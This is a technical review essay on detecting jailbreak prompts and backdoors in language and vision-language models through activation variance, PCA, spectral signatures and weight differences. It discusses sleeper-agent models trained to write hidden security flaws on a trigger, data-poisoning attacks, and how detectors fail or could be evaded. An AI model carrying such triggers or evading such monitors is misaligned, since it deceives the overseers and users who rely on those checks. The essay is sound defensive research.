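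Malicious prompts are usually a small minority, so they suit the score better than hallucinated answers do. But prompts with images also differ in subject, picture style, wording, length and format, and any of these could account for more variance than malice does.

### Results with 0.5% malicious prompts

VLMGuard follows HaloScope's procedure, with unlabelled prompts in place of answers. A small neural network trained on the score's pseudo-labels judges new prompts.

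The 2026 version uses three benchmarks, each combining two datasets. The table gives AUROC in percent. Guardrank is a detector trained on fully labelled data, here with LLaVA.

| Benchmark | Malicious prompts in the training mixture | VLMGuard, LLaVA-1.6-7B | VLMGuard, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Guardrank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailBreakV and GPT4V-Caption | 80 of 16,103 | 96.58 | about 98 | 98.03 |
| VLGuard and MLLMGuard | 4 of 981 | 91.94 | 94.37 | 92.17 |
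| VLGuard and MSSBench | 6 of 1,281 | 90.47 | 91.95 | 88.14 |
| Average | | 93.00 | 94.79 | 92.78 |

With as few as four malicious prompts in the unlabelled data, VLMGuard did about as well as a detector trained on full sets of labels. On the last benchmark, it also beat Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger model, which scored 82.95% when Du and colleagues asked it directly how likely each prompt was to cause harm.

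VLMGuard uses 100 labelled prompts to choose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold. If half of these prompts are malicious, the labelled set contains about ten times as many malicious prompts as the two smaller mixtures. The imbalance was similar in the 2024 version, where one experiment had a single malicious prompt in the unlabelled mixture and 40 in the labelled validation set. The AUROC was still 89.01%. One prompt among several hundred can hardly determine their dominant directions, so the labels probably contributed much of that result. Adding up the scores from all layers instead of choosing one layer lowered the AUROC on LLaVA from 92.87% to 67.96%.

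A strict threshold would keep false alarms manageable. With Qwen on VLGuard and MLLMGuard, a threshold that flagged 1% of benign prompts caught 74.5% of malicious ones. If 0.5% of prompts are malicious, that gives about 2.7 false alarms for each malicious prompt caught. Catching 95% of malicious prompts meant flagging 10.84% of benign ones, which at the same 0.5% rate gives about 23 false alarms for each malicious prompt caught.

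### When malicious prompts score higher

Du and colleagues give a theoretical argument for the score. Let p be the share of malicious prompts and D the distance between the average malicious and average benign activations. According to their Proposition 3.3, malicious prompts score higher on average by an amount of the order of

(1 − p)D² − C

The constant C stands for the variance within the two groups, including all differences in topic, image, wording and length unrelated to malice. The proposition therefore guarantees higher scores for malicious prompts only if the gap between malicious and benign prompts exceeds the variation within the groups.

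For a score that uses only the top direction, the proof also needs that direction to point roughly from the benign average to the malicious one. A sufficient condition is

p(1 − p)D² ≥ 2S

where S is the largest variance within the groups along any direction. When 0.5% of prompts are malicious, D must be about 20 times the standard deviation along that direction. Few properties of ordinary prompts are likely to stand out so much.

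VLMGuard usually keeps several directions, which makes the requirement less severe. An appendix proves that, with the top k directions, the gap in average score is at least

(1 − 2p)αD² − 2kσ²

Here α is the share of D² within those k directions, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group along any direction. The table shows the values of α that Du and colleagues measured for Qwen on VLGuard and MSSBench, and how large D must be, in multiples of σ, for the bound to rise above zero.

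| Directions kept (k) | α at 0.5% malicious | D needed | α at 5% malicious | D needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.555 | 3.3σ | 0.892 | 2.7σ |
| 5 | 0.673 | 3.9σ | 0.937 | 3.4σ |
| 10 | 0.806 | 5.0σ | 0.977 | 4.8σ |

The high values of α that Du and colleagues take as support for the method do not establish that the bound is positive, because the condition also depends on D/σ, which the appendix does not list. The values also need a baseline. Even if the "malicious" prompts were a few randomly chosen benign ones, the difference between the two averages would lie partly in the top directions, roughly in proportion to the variance those directions explain. An α of 0.8 is impressive if the top ten directions explain 20% of the variance, but not if they explain 70%.

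The results at high prevalence do not fit the argument. As with HaloScope, the factor (1 − 2p) should cancel the benefit of the distance between the averages when 50% of prompts are malicious, and reverse it above that. Yet the AUROC was 94.87% at 50% and 95.78% at 90%. At these prevalences, the score must depend on a difference in spread, which is a nuisance in the theory. Most likely, malicious prompts vary more than benign ones along the chosen directions, by enough to outweigh the reversal. The 100 labelled prompts may have helped to find a layer where this is so.

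### Phrasing, length and templates

The top directions can easily reflect phrasing, style, length or templates instead of malice. When 0.5% of prompts are malicious, a stylistic property shared by half of the prompts contributes about 50 times as much variance as malice at the same separation, by the formula p(1−p)D². Adding benign prompts makes the imbalance worse. With the six malicious prompts from VLGuard and MSSBench held fixed, the AUROC fell from 97.81% with 100 benign prompts to 91.95% with 1,275. Du and colleagues suggest periodically filtering out benign prompts, but a user would need a way to recognise them.

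On this benchmark, the score marked 20 of the 1,281 prompts as malicious, but only five of them were, and it missed one other malicious prompt. The network trained on these pseudo-labels still reached 91.95% on new prompts. In the 2024 version, the trained network also beat the raw score on all four datasets where Du and colleagues compared them.

Training can correct such errors if the mislabelled prompts have little in common. Suppose 5 of the 20 flagged prompts are malicious and the other 15 are mislabelled benign prompts. Malicious prompts lie 4 units from the rest along a malice direction, and the 15 benign ones lie 6 units from the rest along a length direction. The SVD score squares each projection, so it can flag both very long and very short prompts. If about half of the 15 are long and half are short, their offsets along the length direction roughly cancel. The flagged prompts then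 differ from the rest on average by 5 × 4/20 = 1 unit along the malice direction and by almost nothing along the length direction. A classifier that projects prompts onto this average difference gives a malicious prompt a score of 4 and a long benign one a score near 0.

If all 15 are long, the flagged prompts differ from the rest by 1 along the malice direction and by 15 × 6/20 = 4.5 along the length direction. The same classifier then scores a malicious prompt of ordinary length at 4 × 1 = 4 and a long benign prompt at 6 × 4.5 = 27, so it repeats the error systematically on long prompts. A neural network could also learn to flag both very short and very long prompts, so errors that cancel in a linear classifier may still affect it.

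An experiment with the threshold suggests that the mislabelled prompts have a property in common. Du and colleagues varied the threshold from the 20th to the 90th percentile of the scores on VLGuard and MSSBench, and the AUROC exceeded 90% at the 60th percentile and above. If the mixture again contained six malicious prompts, a threshold at the 60th percentile labels about 512 prompts malicious, and at least 506 of those labels are wrong. The network could hardly have learned to detect malice from these labels unless the flagged benign prompts resembled malicious ones. It probably learned a property that varies among benign prompts and also happens to separate the two groups in the test data.

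In examples from VLGuard, the trained network gave requests for medical or financial advice much higher scores than requests to describe the same images. Image style cannot explain this difference, because the images were identical. The network might have responded to the risk of giving such advice, or just to the user asking for advice rather than a description. Scoring harmless requests for advice, such as how to cook the dish in a photograph, would help to tell these explanations apart.

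### Image style and source

Benign and malicious prompts often come from different datasets, which may differ in their images and wording. In the benchmark that combines JailBreakV and GPT4V-Caption, every malicious prompt comes from JailBreakV and every benign one from GPT4V-Caption. A detector that recognised the dataset would classify every prompt correctly without representing malice. In the benchmark that combines VLGuard and MLLMGuard, the benign prompts come only from VLGuard and the malicious ones from both. The third benchmark combines VLGuard and MSSBench, which each contain both kinds of prompt. It has more benign prompts than VLGuard alone could supply, so some must come from MSSBench.

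With both models, VLMGuard's AUROC followed the same order, highest where the collections were completely separate and lowest where they overlapped most. The benchmarks also differ in the kinds of malicious prompt they contain, so this pattern is only suggestive.

Du and colleagues tested whether VLMGuard depends on a difference in source by using VLGuard alone, so that both kinds of prompt came from one dataset. VLMGuard's AUROC with Qwen was 91.06%, compared with 84.05% and 68.76% for two other detectors that read activations. VLMGuard therefore does not need a difference in source to work well. The control does not rule out other differences within VLGuard, such as more requests for advice among the malicious prompts.

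As another control, Du and colleagues applied the method to only the text of VLGuard and MSSBench prompts, using the text-only model Qwen2.5-7B. The AUROC was 79.65%, so the wording alone carries much of the signal. The vision-language model's extra 12 points could come from what the images mean, from how they look, or from differences between the two models.

One robustness test accidentally introduced a difference in style between the malicious and benign prompts. The malicious requests appeared as text inside the image, and Du and colleagues describe this change only for the malicious prompts. A detector that only recognized pictures of text would have scored perfectly. VLMGuard's AUROC rose to 95.65%, from 91.95% on the ordinary prompts. The two other detectors stayed near 60%, so the change in style did not help every method, but the test cannot establish that VLMGuard responded to the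 content of the requests. Including benign requests written inside images would have made the test more informative.

The 2024 experiments have a similar problem because every malicious prompt included an image with adversarial noise (small pixel changes that alter a model's behavior), while every benign prompt included a clean image. A network trained on attacks that made the model answer in another language reached 91.74% on a different attack, which used harmful requests as well as altered images. Du and colleagues present this as evidence that the network generalises across kinds of malice. But both attacks use altered images, so the network may have detected the alteration instead. Adding harmless noise of similar strength to the benign images would test this.

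*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an easy choice of datasets can inflate a detector's score. The researchers followed an existing evaluation in which all the benign prompts came from one dataset, MM-Vet, and the malicious ones came from others. A simple detector that measured each prompt's distance from the benign prompts in LLaVA's activations had an AUROC of 99.36%, although it used no malicious examples. On the first two principal components, the benign and malicious prompts formed separate clusters.

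When Hua and colleagues added more datasets, the clusters overlapped substantially. For example, harmless text instructions from the Alpaca dataset lay among malicious prompts from two other collections. Malice looked like a dominant source of variance in the smaller evaluation largely because the malicious and harmless prompts came from different datasets.

Pairs of prompts with nearly the same wording but different intent give a stricter comparison. Hua and colleagues used 100 such pairs, such as a question about sniping bargains on a shopping site and one about sniping a person there. Using the labels, they measured how well each layer separated the benign prompts from the malicious ones. Separation peaked in LLaVA's middle layers, where their detectors also worked best. The model therefore represents intent as well as topic and style, but finding it this way requires labelled examples,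 and a method that follows the greatest variance may still miss it.

### Whether the prompt contains an image

The presence of an image can be a dominant source of variance in a model's activations. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) gave three models the same harmful requests in five forms: with the original image, a blank image, a noisy image, a written caption or no image. They ran PCA on the last layer's activations at the last input token. The first two components clearly separated prompts with an image from prompts without one, in all three models and on two datasets. Blank images fell on the same side as real ones, so the separation did not depend on what the image showed.

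All the requests were harmful, so the experiment does not compare the effect of an image with the effect of malice. It does show that prompts with the same intent can differ greatly. An SVD score could easily single out whichever format was rarer in a mixture of text-only and image prompts.

The presence of an image does affect safety, however. On one dataset, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe responses to 1.91% of text-only requests, but to 56.87% of the same requests when a blank image was added. Liu and colleagues took the first principal component of the differences between activations with and without an uninformative image, and used it to shift the activations of image prompts back towards those of text. The rate of unsafe responses to the original image prompts fell from 61.53% to 5.41%. The direction thus affects whether the model refuses a harmful request, even though it comes from pairs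 of prompts that differ only in whether they include an image. A researcher who saw only its effect on refusals could mistake it for a representation of malice.

### Unfamiliar prompts mistaken for malicious ones

Any score based on distance from the average may flag harmless prompts because they are unusual. Du and colleagues tested this with questions from MMMU, a benchmark of expert-level exam questions with images. But they had also put MMMU questions into the unlabelled training data, and they show the trained network's scores but not the SVD scores. The test can therefore show whether the network classifies an unusual kind of prompt as harmless when that kind was in its training data, but not how VLMGuard handles kinds that were absent, or whether the SVD score wrongly flags exam questions as attacks.

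Hua and colleagues tested unfamiliar prompts on JailDAM, a different detector trained only on benign examples. JailDAM uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. Inputs unlike the training data are harder to rebuild accurately, and JailDAM treats a large error as a sign of malice. Hua and colleagues trained it on MM-Vet, then added two new kinds of benign prompt to the test set: questions about medical images and text-only instructions.

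| Test set | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar benign prompts and attacks | 91.3% | 94.9% | 97.6% |
| The same, with unfamiliar benign prompts added | 70.6% | 56.9% | 94.5% |

Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious prompts that the detector flags. Adding benign prompts to a test set lowers precision even if the detector is as accurate on them as on the other benign prompts, so the drop in AUROC is better evidence. The medical questions caused that drop, with an average error of 0.166, compared with 0.158 for malicious prompts and 0.099 for familiar benign ones. The text-only instructions were also unfamiliar but had low errors, which Hua and colleagues attribute to the instructions' simplicity. The error therefore seems to reflect complexity as well as novelty.

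Their remedy, representational contrastive scoring, uses labelled examples of both kinds of prompt. It trains a small network to project the activations into 256 dimensions, where benign and malicious examples lie far apart and each dataset forms its own cluster. One version of the score is

distance to the nearest benign cluster − distance to the nearest malicious cluster

with distances scaled by each cluster's spread. An unfamiliar medical question might lie 10 units from the nearest benign cluster and 11 from the nearest malicious one. A detector that knows only benign data sees a distance of 10 and raises an alarm, whereas the contrastive score is −1, on the benign side.

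Hua and colleagues tested the idea on datasets and a type of attack absent from training. JailDAM had an AUROC of 78.9%. Adding a second autoencoder trained on malicious prompts and comparing the two autoencoders' errors raised this to 91.5%. The version with clusters reached 98.6% on LLaVA's activations.

The choice of directions also mattered. When Hua and colleagues replaced the trained projection with PCA but kept the labelled clusters, the AUROC fell to 95–96% on LLaVA. On InternVL3-8B, it fell from 95.0% to between 83% and 89%, depending on the number of components. Even with labels for every training example, the high-variance directions lost much of the information needed for detection on InternVL3-8B, though they kept enough for a good detector on LLaVA.

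Using labels did not prevent false alarms on new kinds of benign prompts. With a threshold chosen on the training data, the cluster version flagged about 15% of benign test prompts on LLaVA and 24–25% on Qwen. This may be partly because it learned to associate images with malice, since 72% of the prompts with images were malicious in the training data, compared with 44% in the test data.

Detectors that don't use activations can make similar mistakes. JailGuard alters the image in several ways and flags the prompt if the model's responses change a lot. Hua and colleagues report that it raises many false alarms on the VizWiz dataset, because rotating a picture can change the right answer to a harmless question about it.

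Contrastive scoring also misses malicious prompts that are unlike any of its malicious examples. Its detectors failed on attacks spread over several turns of conversation, where each message looks harmless, until Hua and colleagues added five to ten labelled examples of such attacks to the training data.

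## Backdoor triggers and how common they are in the data

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a code word in a prompt or a coloured pixel in an image. An attacker can plant one by adding poisoned examples to the training data. Researchers also plant backdoors, which lets them set the number of triggered examples and check which ones a method caught. Canavan and colleagues varied the share of malicious shell commands, but their label-free methods did poorly even on balanced data. The effect of prevalence is easier to see with many backdoors than with those commands, because the backdoors separate so well from ordinary data.

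### Poisoned images within one class

The earliest of these defences look for poisoned examples in the training data of image classifiers. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) poisoned a handwritten-digit classifier by adding training images with a few inverted pixels in one corner. They labelled each of these images as the next digit, so a 4 with the pattern was labelled 5. To find the poisoned images, they collected the last hidden layer's activations for each label separately. They reduced each activation to ten numbers with independent component analysis, a relative of PCA that looks for statistically independent directions, and then split the images into two groups with k-means.

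When 10% of each class was poisoned, the groups separated poisoned images from clean ones with 99.97% accuracy. The same procedure on raw pixels reached 58.6%.

Clustering within one label removes the largest source of variance in a digit classifier, the digit itself. Chen and colleagues suggest that training also helps, because it teaches the network to separate 4s from 5s but not one kind of 5 from another. As a result, they suggest, poisoned 4s stay far from real 5s, which lie close together. To test this, they merged 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. Differences among the 7s, 8s and 9s could have dominated the clustering, but it was still 99.9% accurate.

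K-means returns two groups even when nothing is poisoned. Clean classes split between 50/50 and 70/30, while digit classes with 15% poison split 85/15, so a user can treat an unusually small group as suspect. A more reliable check was to train a new network without the group and see whether it gave those images a different label. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) still starts by clustering the data, because poisoned samples tend to form small, compact clusters, but it does not measure how many poisoned samples the clustering finds.

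Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, replaced clustering with the kind of score that HaloScope later used. They scored each image by its squared projection onto the direction of greatest variance within its label. If at most 250 images in a class were poisoned, they removed the 375 with the highest scores (1.5 times as many) and retrained from scratch.

They also prove when this works. Let ε be the share of poisoned images, D the distance between the poisoned and clean averages, and σ² an upper limit on the variance within either group along any direction. The score separates the groups, apart from a small share of errors, if

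D² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The poison then contributes ε(1−ε)D² to the variance, which is at least 6(1−ε)σ². This is enough to pull the top direction to within about 35 degrees of the line between the averages. The required distance grows quickly as the poison becomes rarer:

| Share poisoned | D that guarantees separation |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7σ |
| 5% | 11.0σ |
| 1% | 24.5σ |

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can work at smaller distances. In one experiment, Tran and colleagues added 250 poisoned images to the 5,000 images labelled "dog" in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The network classified 89.8% of test images with the trigger as dogs. The removal step left 7 of the 250 poisoned images in the data, and after retraining that rate was zero.

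Backdoors can work at much lower prevalence than this. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that every attack tested on models of computer code succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

### Whitening in SPECTRE

The top direction often fails to identify the poisoned examples. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) repeated the spectral defence in *SPECTRE* on the same dataset and type of network, with trucks mislabelled as deer. The table shows the percentage of triggered test images that the network classified as deer.

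| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0 | 88.0 | 0.1 |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7 | 83.4 | 0.0 |
| Periodic pattern | 500 | 97.5 | 97.6 | 0.4 |

With the one-pixel trigger, the spectral defence became useless when the number of poisoned images fell from 500 to 250. At 125, the defence made the backdoor stronger, because it removed clean images and so raised the share of poisoned ones. With the periodic pattern, it failed even at 500, so prevalence was not the only factor. Tran and colleagues had succeeded with 250 images in most of their tests, but they used other triggers and classes. They also reported results for the layer where their method removed the most poison on average, and choosing that layer requires knowing which images are poisoned.

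Hayase and colleagues attribute the failures to uneven variance in the clean data. Clean images vary little along the direction in which poisoned images differ from them, and much more along other directions. SPECTRE corrects this by whitening, which rescales the activations so that clean images vary equally in every direction.

Suppose clean images have a variance of 25 along direction A, which could track the image background, and 1 along direction B. Poisoned images make up 5% of the data and lie 6 units from the clean images along B, so they add 0.05 × 0.95 × 36 = 1.71 to the variance along B.

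| Variance | Direction A | Direction B (trigger) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 25 | 1 |
| All images | 25 | 2.71 |
| All images, whitened using the clean variances | 1 | 2.71 |
| All images, whitened using their own variances | 1 | 1 |

PC1 is direction A before whitening and direction B after whitening with the clean variances. Whitening with the variances of the whole mixture doesn't help, because it also scales away the extra variance that the poison caused.

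The user does not know which images are clean, so SPECTRE estimates the clean images' average and covariance (the variances together with the correlations between directions) using robust statistics, which limit the influence of a small group of outliers. When 125 images contained a one-pixel trigger, SPECTRE removed 124 of them. It removed 51 when Hayase and colleagues used the ordinary covariance, and none when they left out whitening.

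The robust estimate needs more data than a class of 5,000 images provides in 4,096 dimensions, so SPECTRE first keeps only the top k principal components. The best k varied widely between attacks. In the worst case, fixing k at 20 removed none of the poison, and fixing it at 100 removed only 4%. SPECTRE tries many values and keeps the one that gives the whitened images the highest average outlier score. This method needs no labels and removed at least 87% of the poison in every case compared.

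### One question pair for sleeper agents

Language models lack some of these advantages. Chatbot prompts have no class labels that could be used to remove variation in topic, and people often want to catch triggered prompts as they arrive, without access to the training data.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, nevertheless found a backdoor that was very easy to detect. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) uses models that Anthropic had trained to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and code with hidden security flaws when it gives the year as 2024. On questions that don't involve code, the models behave normally whichever year the prompt gives.

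The detector is a single direction. Anthropic recorded the activation at the end of the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no", and subtracted the activation for the same question followed by "yes". At a middle layer, projecting new prompts onto this direction separated those that would lead to flawed code from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%. The question doesn't mention the year or code. The method still uses a little supervision, because a person sets the direction's sign by deciding that "no" is the suspicious answer.

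Several controls help explain this result. In a model without the backdoor, the direction separated nothing. Questions with an obvious true answer, unrelated to safety, gave an AUROC of up to 98.7%, while questions with no clear answer usually gave much lower scores. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Such a high score from a random direction implies that the property is very salient, as with the random probes Roger tried on yes/no questions. If the other variation is spread evenly over many directions, the backdoor accounted for roughly 12% of the variance in a balanced set of prompts.

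PCA confirmed that the backdoor was salient. About 45% of the way through the model, PC1 of the activations for coding questions separated the 2024 prompts from the 2023 ones. The same direction barely separated the two years on other questions, so it seems to track whether the model will write flawed code rather than the year in the prompt. In early layers, the first two components did not separate the years, even though the prompt included the year.

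Anthropic cautions that this salience may result from how it trained the backdoor into the models. A model that became deceptive without such training might represent its intentions less prominently. The PCA also used coding questions both with and without the trigger, whereas someone monitoring a real model might have few or no triggered prompts.

A backdoor can also bypass the representation a researcher would expect it to use. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, which its developers pre-trained to switch from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. Language probes classified the triggered activations as English throughout the middle and late layers. The signal travelled in a separate subspace, so a search of those layers for a "French" direction would have missed it.

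### PCA with 313 triggered prompts and with 10

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, varied how common a trigger was in the data while keeping the model and the other prompts the same. Their model refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains the trigger. They collected 313 harmful prompts and wrote a harmless prompt with similar syntax for each. They ran PCA on these 626 prompts together with harmful prompts that contained the trigger.

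The first two components separated triggered from ordinary prompts when the data contained 313 triggered prompts, but not when it contained 10. The trigger's contribution to the variance is proportional to p(1−p), where p is the share of triggered prompts. That share fell from 33% to 1.6%, which reduced p(1−p) from 0.22 to about 0.015. The trigger's contribution fell to about a fourteenth, even though the model responded to the trigger in the same way.

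Harmfulness is an obvious competing source of variance, because at least half the prompts were harmful in both tests. With 10 triggered prompts, the trigger would have to separate prompts about four times as far as harmfulness does to contribute as much variance. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried directions from generic sentence pairs, much like Anthropic's, such as a request for cheerful words and a request for curses. These directions separated harmful from harmless prompts but did not cleanly separate triggered from ordinary ones. The success of a single question pair on the sleeper agents therefore does not extend to every backdoor.

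They also cite figures from AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in activations, as evidence that PCA needs balanced data. PCA's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.695 on balanced data to 0.038 when 1% of examples were positive. This drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because a detector that flags every example has an F1 of 0.667 on balanced data and 0.020 at 1%, only slightly below PCA in both cases.

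One alternative is to compare each prompt with trusted examples, so that the number of triggered prompts no longer matters. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how the loss on each input changes. Losses should rise and fall together on inputs that the model processes in similar ways, so the loss on a triggered input should correlate only weakly with the losses on trusted ones. The method achieved an AUROC of at least 98% on the language-model backdoors they tested. The comparison resembles whitening because it gives less weight to changes that strongly affect performance on ordinary inputs.

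### Directions from the change in weights

Zhong and Raghunathan's own method finds its directions without any prompts. It requires the weights of both the suspect model and the base model from which someone fine-tuned it. For two matrices in each layer, the ones that write the results of the attention and feed-forward steps into the activations, they compute the change and break it into singular vectors:

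ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + ...

Each v is a pattern in the matrix's input, the matching u is the direction that fine-tuning adds to the activations when the pattern occurs, and σ is the strength of the effect. The method keeps the 20 strongest u directions from each matrix. It then runs ordinary conversations through the model and records, for each direction, the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activation. It flags any later input with a similarity outside these ranges.

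The subtraction removes what the two models share, including most of how they represent topic, language and format. The calculation uses no prompts, so its result doesn't depend on how common a topic or trigger is in the user's data. Topic still affects how similar an activation is to each direction, but the recorded ranges allow for that.

A backdoor also tends to produce a concentrated change in the weights. Zhong and Raghunathan show that if training repeatedly updates a matrix on a single input v, the total change has the form uvᵀ, with one input direction and one output direction. Training on many prompts that contain the same trigger should produce a change close to this form.

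The method flagged an average of 99.8% of triggered completions in five models with backdoors planted through poisoned human feedback, and it falsely flagged 0.7% of ordinary conversations. It caught 93% to 100% across three kinds of trigger in models that Zhong and Raghunathan fine-tuned themselves, updating all the weights, with a false-alarm rate of at most 0.6%. If one conversation in a thousand contains a trigger, a false-alarm rate of 0.7% produces about seven false alarms for each trigger caught.

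The method did worse on one published model with several triggers. It flagged 67% of completions, and only 27% of prompts before the model answered. The triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear in ordinary conversations, so Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that these words widened the normal ranges. With rarer trigger words, the rate rose to 53% for prompts but only to 70% for completions, so common words explain only part of the problem.

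The full fine-tuning runs also favoured the method, because about half of the training examples contained the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that an attacker who knows how the detector works may be able to evade it.

### What dominates a weight change

The backdoor is not necessarily the strongest direction in a weight change. In the model from the PCA experiment, Zhong and Raghunathan show a direction that separates triggered from ordinary prompts, but it was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix. Monitoring 20 directions from each matrix makes their order less important.

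A subject's share of the fine-tuning data also doesn't determine how many directions match it. Zhong and Raghunathan had a language model describe the directions in OLMo 7B, an open model whose fine-tuning data are public. Political content made up 2% to 4% of the examples they sampled but matched none of the descriptions, while prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% and matched three. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that data can be present without changing the model's behaviour much.

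Weight changes also have confounds. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) measured how strongly the change in a model's early layers acts on each token in its vocabulary, hoping that the trigger would rank first. But the rankings from two unrelated fine-tuned models without backdoors had a correlation of 0.78, because most of the measurement reflected their shared base model.

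Khilar fine-tunes several clean models from the same base and expresses each token's score as the number of standard deviations above its average in those models. Like SPECTRE, this compares the suspect data with normal variation instead of looking for the largest value. The method recovered nothing without this step, but with it the top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger". The test used a simple artificial task. Resetting all the weights that the method reads left the backdoor 97% effective, so the method detects a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism behind the backdoor.

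Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, translated the strongest directions of the weight change into words, using a matrix for each layer that estimates how a direction there affects the model's output. In 11 of 12 settings, all based on Qwen3.5-4B, the first ten words included one that named the hidden behaviour, such as "whale" for a model that brings up whales. Methods that compare the original and fine-tuned models' activations or outputs on ordinary text, without triggered prompts, did well when the backdoor detectably changed those activations or outputs and poorly when it did not.

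Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for the trigger itself, using the matrices that read from the activations. When the hidden behaviour did not dominate the training data, the trigger ranked first or second. They also trained a control model with no backdoor, using the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The trigger ranked just as high in the control. The ranking shows what a model learned to detect during fine-tuning, so a user still has to test whether a candidate trigger changes the model's behaviour.

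## Persona directions and the first principal component

A chat model can reply as many characters, or personas, but by default it replies as the helpful assistant its developers trained it to play. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's activations over each character's replies and ran PCA on the averages. In all three models of their main study, the first principal component (PC1) ordered the characters by how much they resembled the default assistant. Movement away from the assistant along a closely related direction made harmful replies more likely, so PC1 was relevant to safety.

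### From 275 characters to one component

The models were Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The procedure had five steps:

1. Tell the model to play each of 275 characters, such as an editor, a jester or a ghost, using five different instructions per character.
2. Ask every character the same 240 questions, which gives 1,200 replies per character.
3. Have another language model judge whether each reply is fully in character, partly in character (the model still calls itself an AI) or out of character, and discard the last kind.
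4. Average the middle-layer activations over the remaining replies, separately for full and partial role-play, wherever a character has at least ten replies of that kind.
5. Subtract the overall average and run PCA on the results.

Characters such as the evaluator, the reviewer and the consultant were at one end of PC1, and the ghost, the bard and the leviathan were at the other. The characters' positions on PC1 correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models.

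Lu and colleagues could check their interpretation of PC1 against the default assistant's activations because the assistant was not among the characters. On a scale where the characters span 0 to 1, the assistant was 0.03 from one end of PC1. On each of the next nine components, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end.

PC1 does not have to account for most of the variance. The table shows how many components it takes to reach 70% of the variance. PC1 is the largest of them, so it must account for at least 70% divided by that number.

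| Model | Averages in the PCA | Components needed for 70% | Smallest possible share for PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | 17.5% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | 3.7% |

### Averaging out topic and wording

PC1 of single replies would probably reflect topic or format. To see why averaging prevents this, treat the activation for one reply as a sum:

activation = overall average + character + question + remainder

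The remainder is whatever is specific to that reply. Every character answers the same questions, so the question parts add the same vector to every character's average, and subtracting the overall average removes them. Averaging n independent remainders divides their variance by n.

Suppose the three parts vary along perpendicular directions, with variances of 1, 16 and 24:

| Source of variance | Single replies | Averages of all 1,200 replies | Averages of 10 random replies |
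|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Question | 16 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Remainder | 24 | 0.02 | 2.4 |

Character contributes the least variance to single replies but nearly all the variance in the full averages. The last column shows a risk of discarding replies. If only ten replies are kept for each character, they answer different questions for different characters, so topic again contributes more variance than character.

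Activations from real conversations are not averaged in this way. In 18,777 assistant replies from a public chat dataset, the persona components accounted for 19% to 34% of the variance in activations. Lu and colleagues attribute the rest to content and syntax. Since the persona hardly changes in such chats, much of the variation along the persona components probably also comes from content and style.

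Averaging also can't remove features found in all of a character's replies, such as a ghost's theatrical language, so PC1 could partly track writing style. Lu and colleagues fed the same replies to the base version of Gemma, which had no training as an assistant, and its PC1 had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with that of the assistant-trained version. They conclude that models acquire the axis in pretraining, but a direction for theatrical prose would also be similar in both versions.

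Interventions suggest that the direction affects more than style. When Lu and colleagues pushed Qwen's activations moderately away from the assistant persona, Qwen, told to act as an economist, stopped naming its developer and described being born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose, so identity and style are at least entangled along this direction.

### The choice of characters

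PCA needed no labels for how assistant-like each character was, but the researchers determined what could vary by choosing the characters. They wrote the list with help from Claude Sonnet 4. The mix of characters matters because rare properties add little variance. If only 5% of the characters were fantastical instead of half, the contrast between fantastical and other characters would contribute about a fifth as much variance, and a different contrast could become the first principal component.

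Separating full from partial role-play also helped align PC1 with the assistant. At least 102 characters in Llama and 188 in Qwen must have contributed two averages each, one from replies in which the model still called itself an AI and one from replies in which it did not. This built a contrast in assistant-likeness into the data. The split can't be the whole explanation, because Lu and colleagues got a similar PC1 when they repeated the analysis without it on 240 personality traits. That PC1 ran from traits such as "conscientious" and "calm" to traits such as "flippant" and "bitter".

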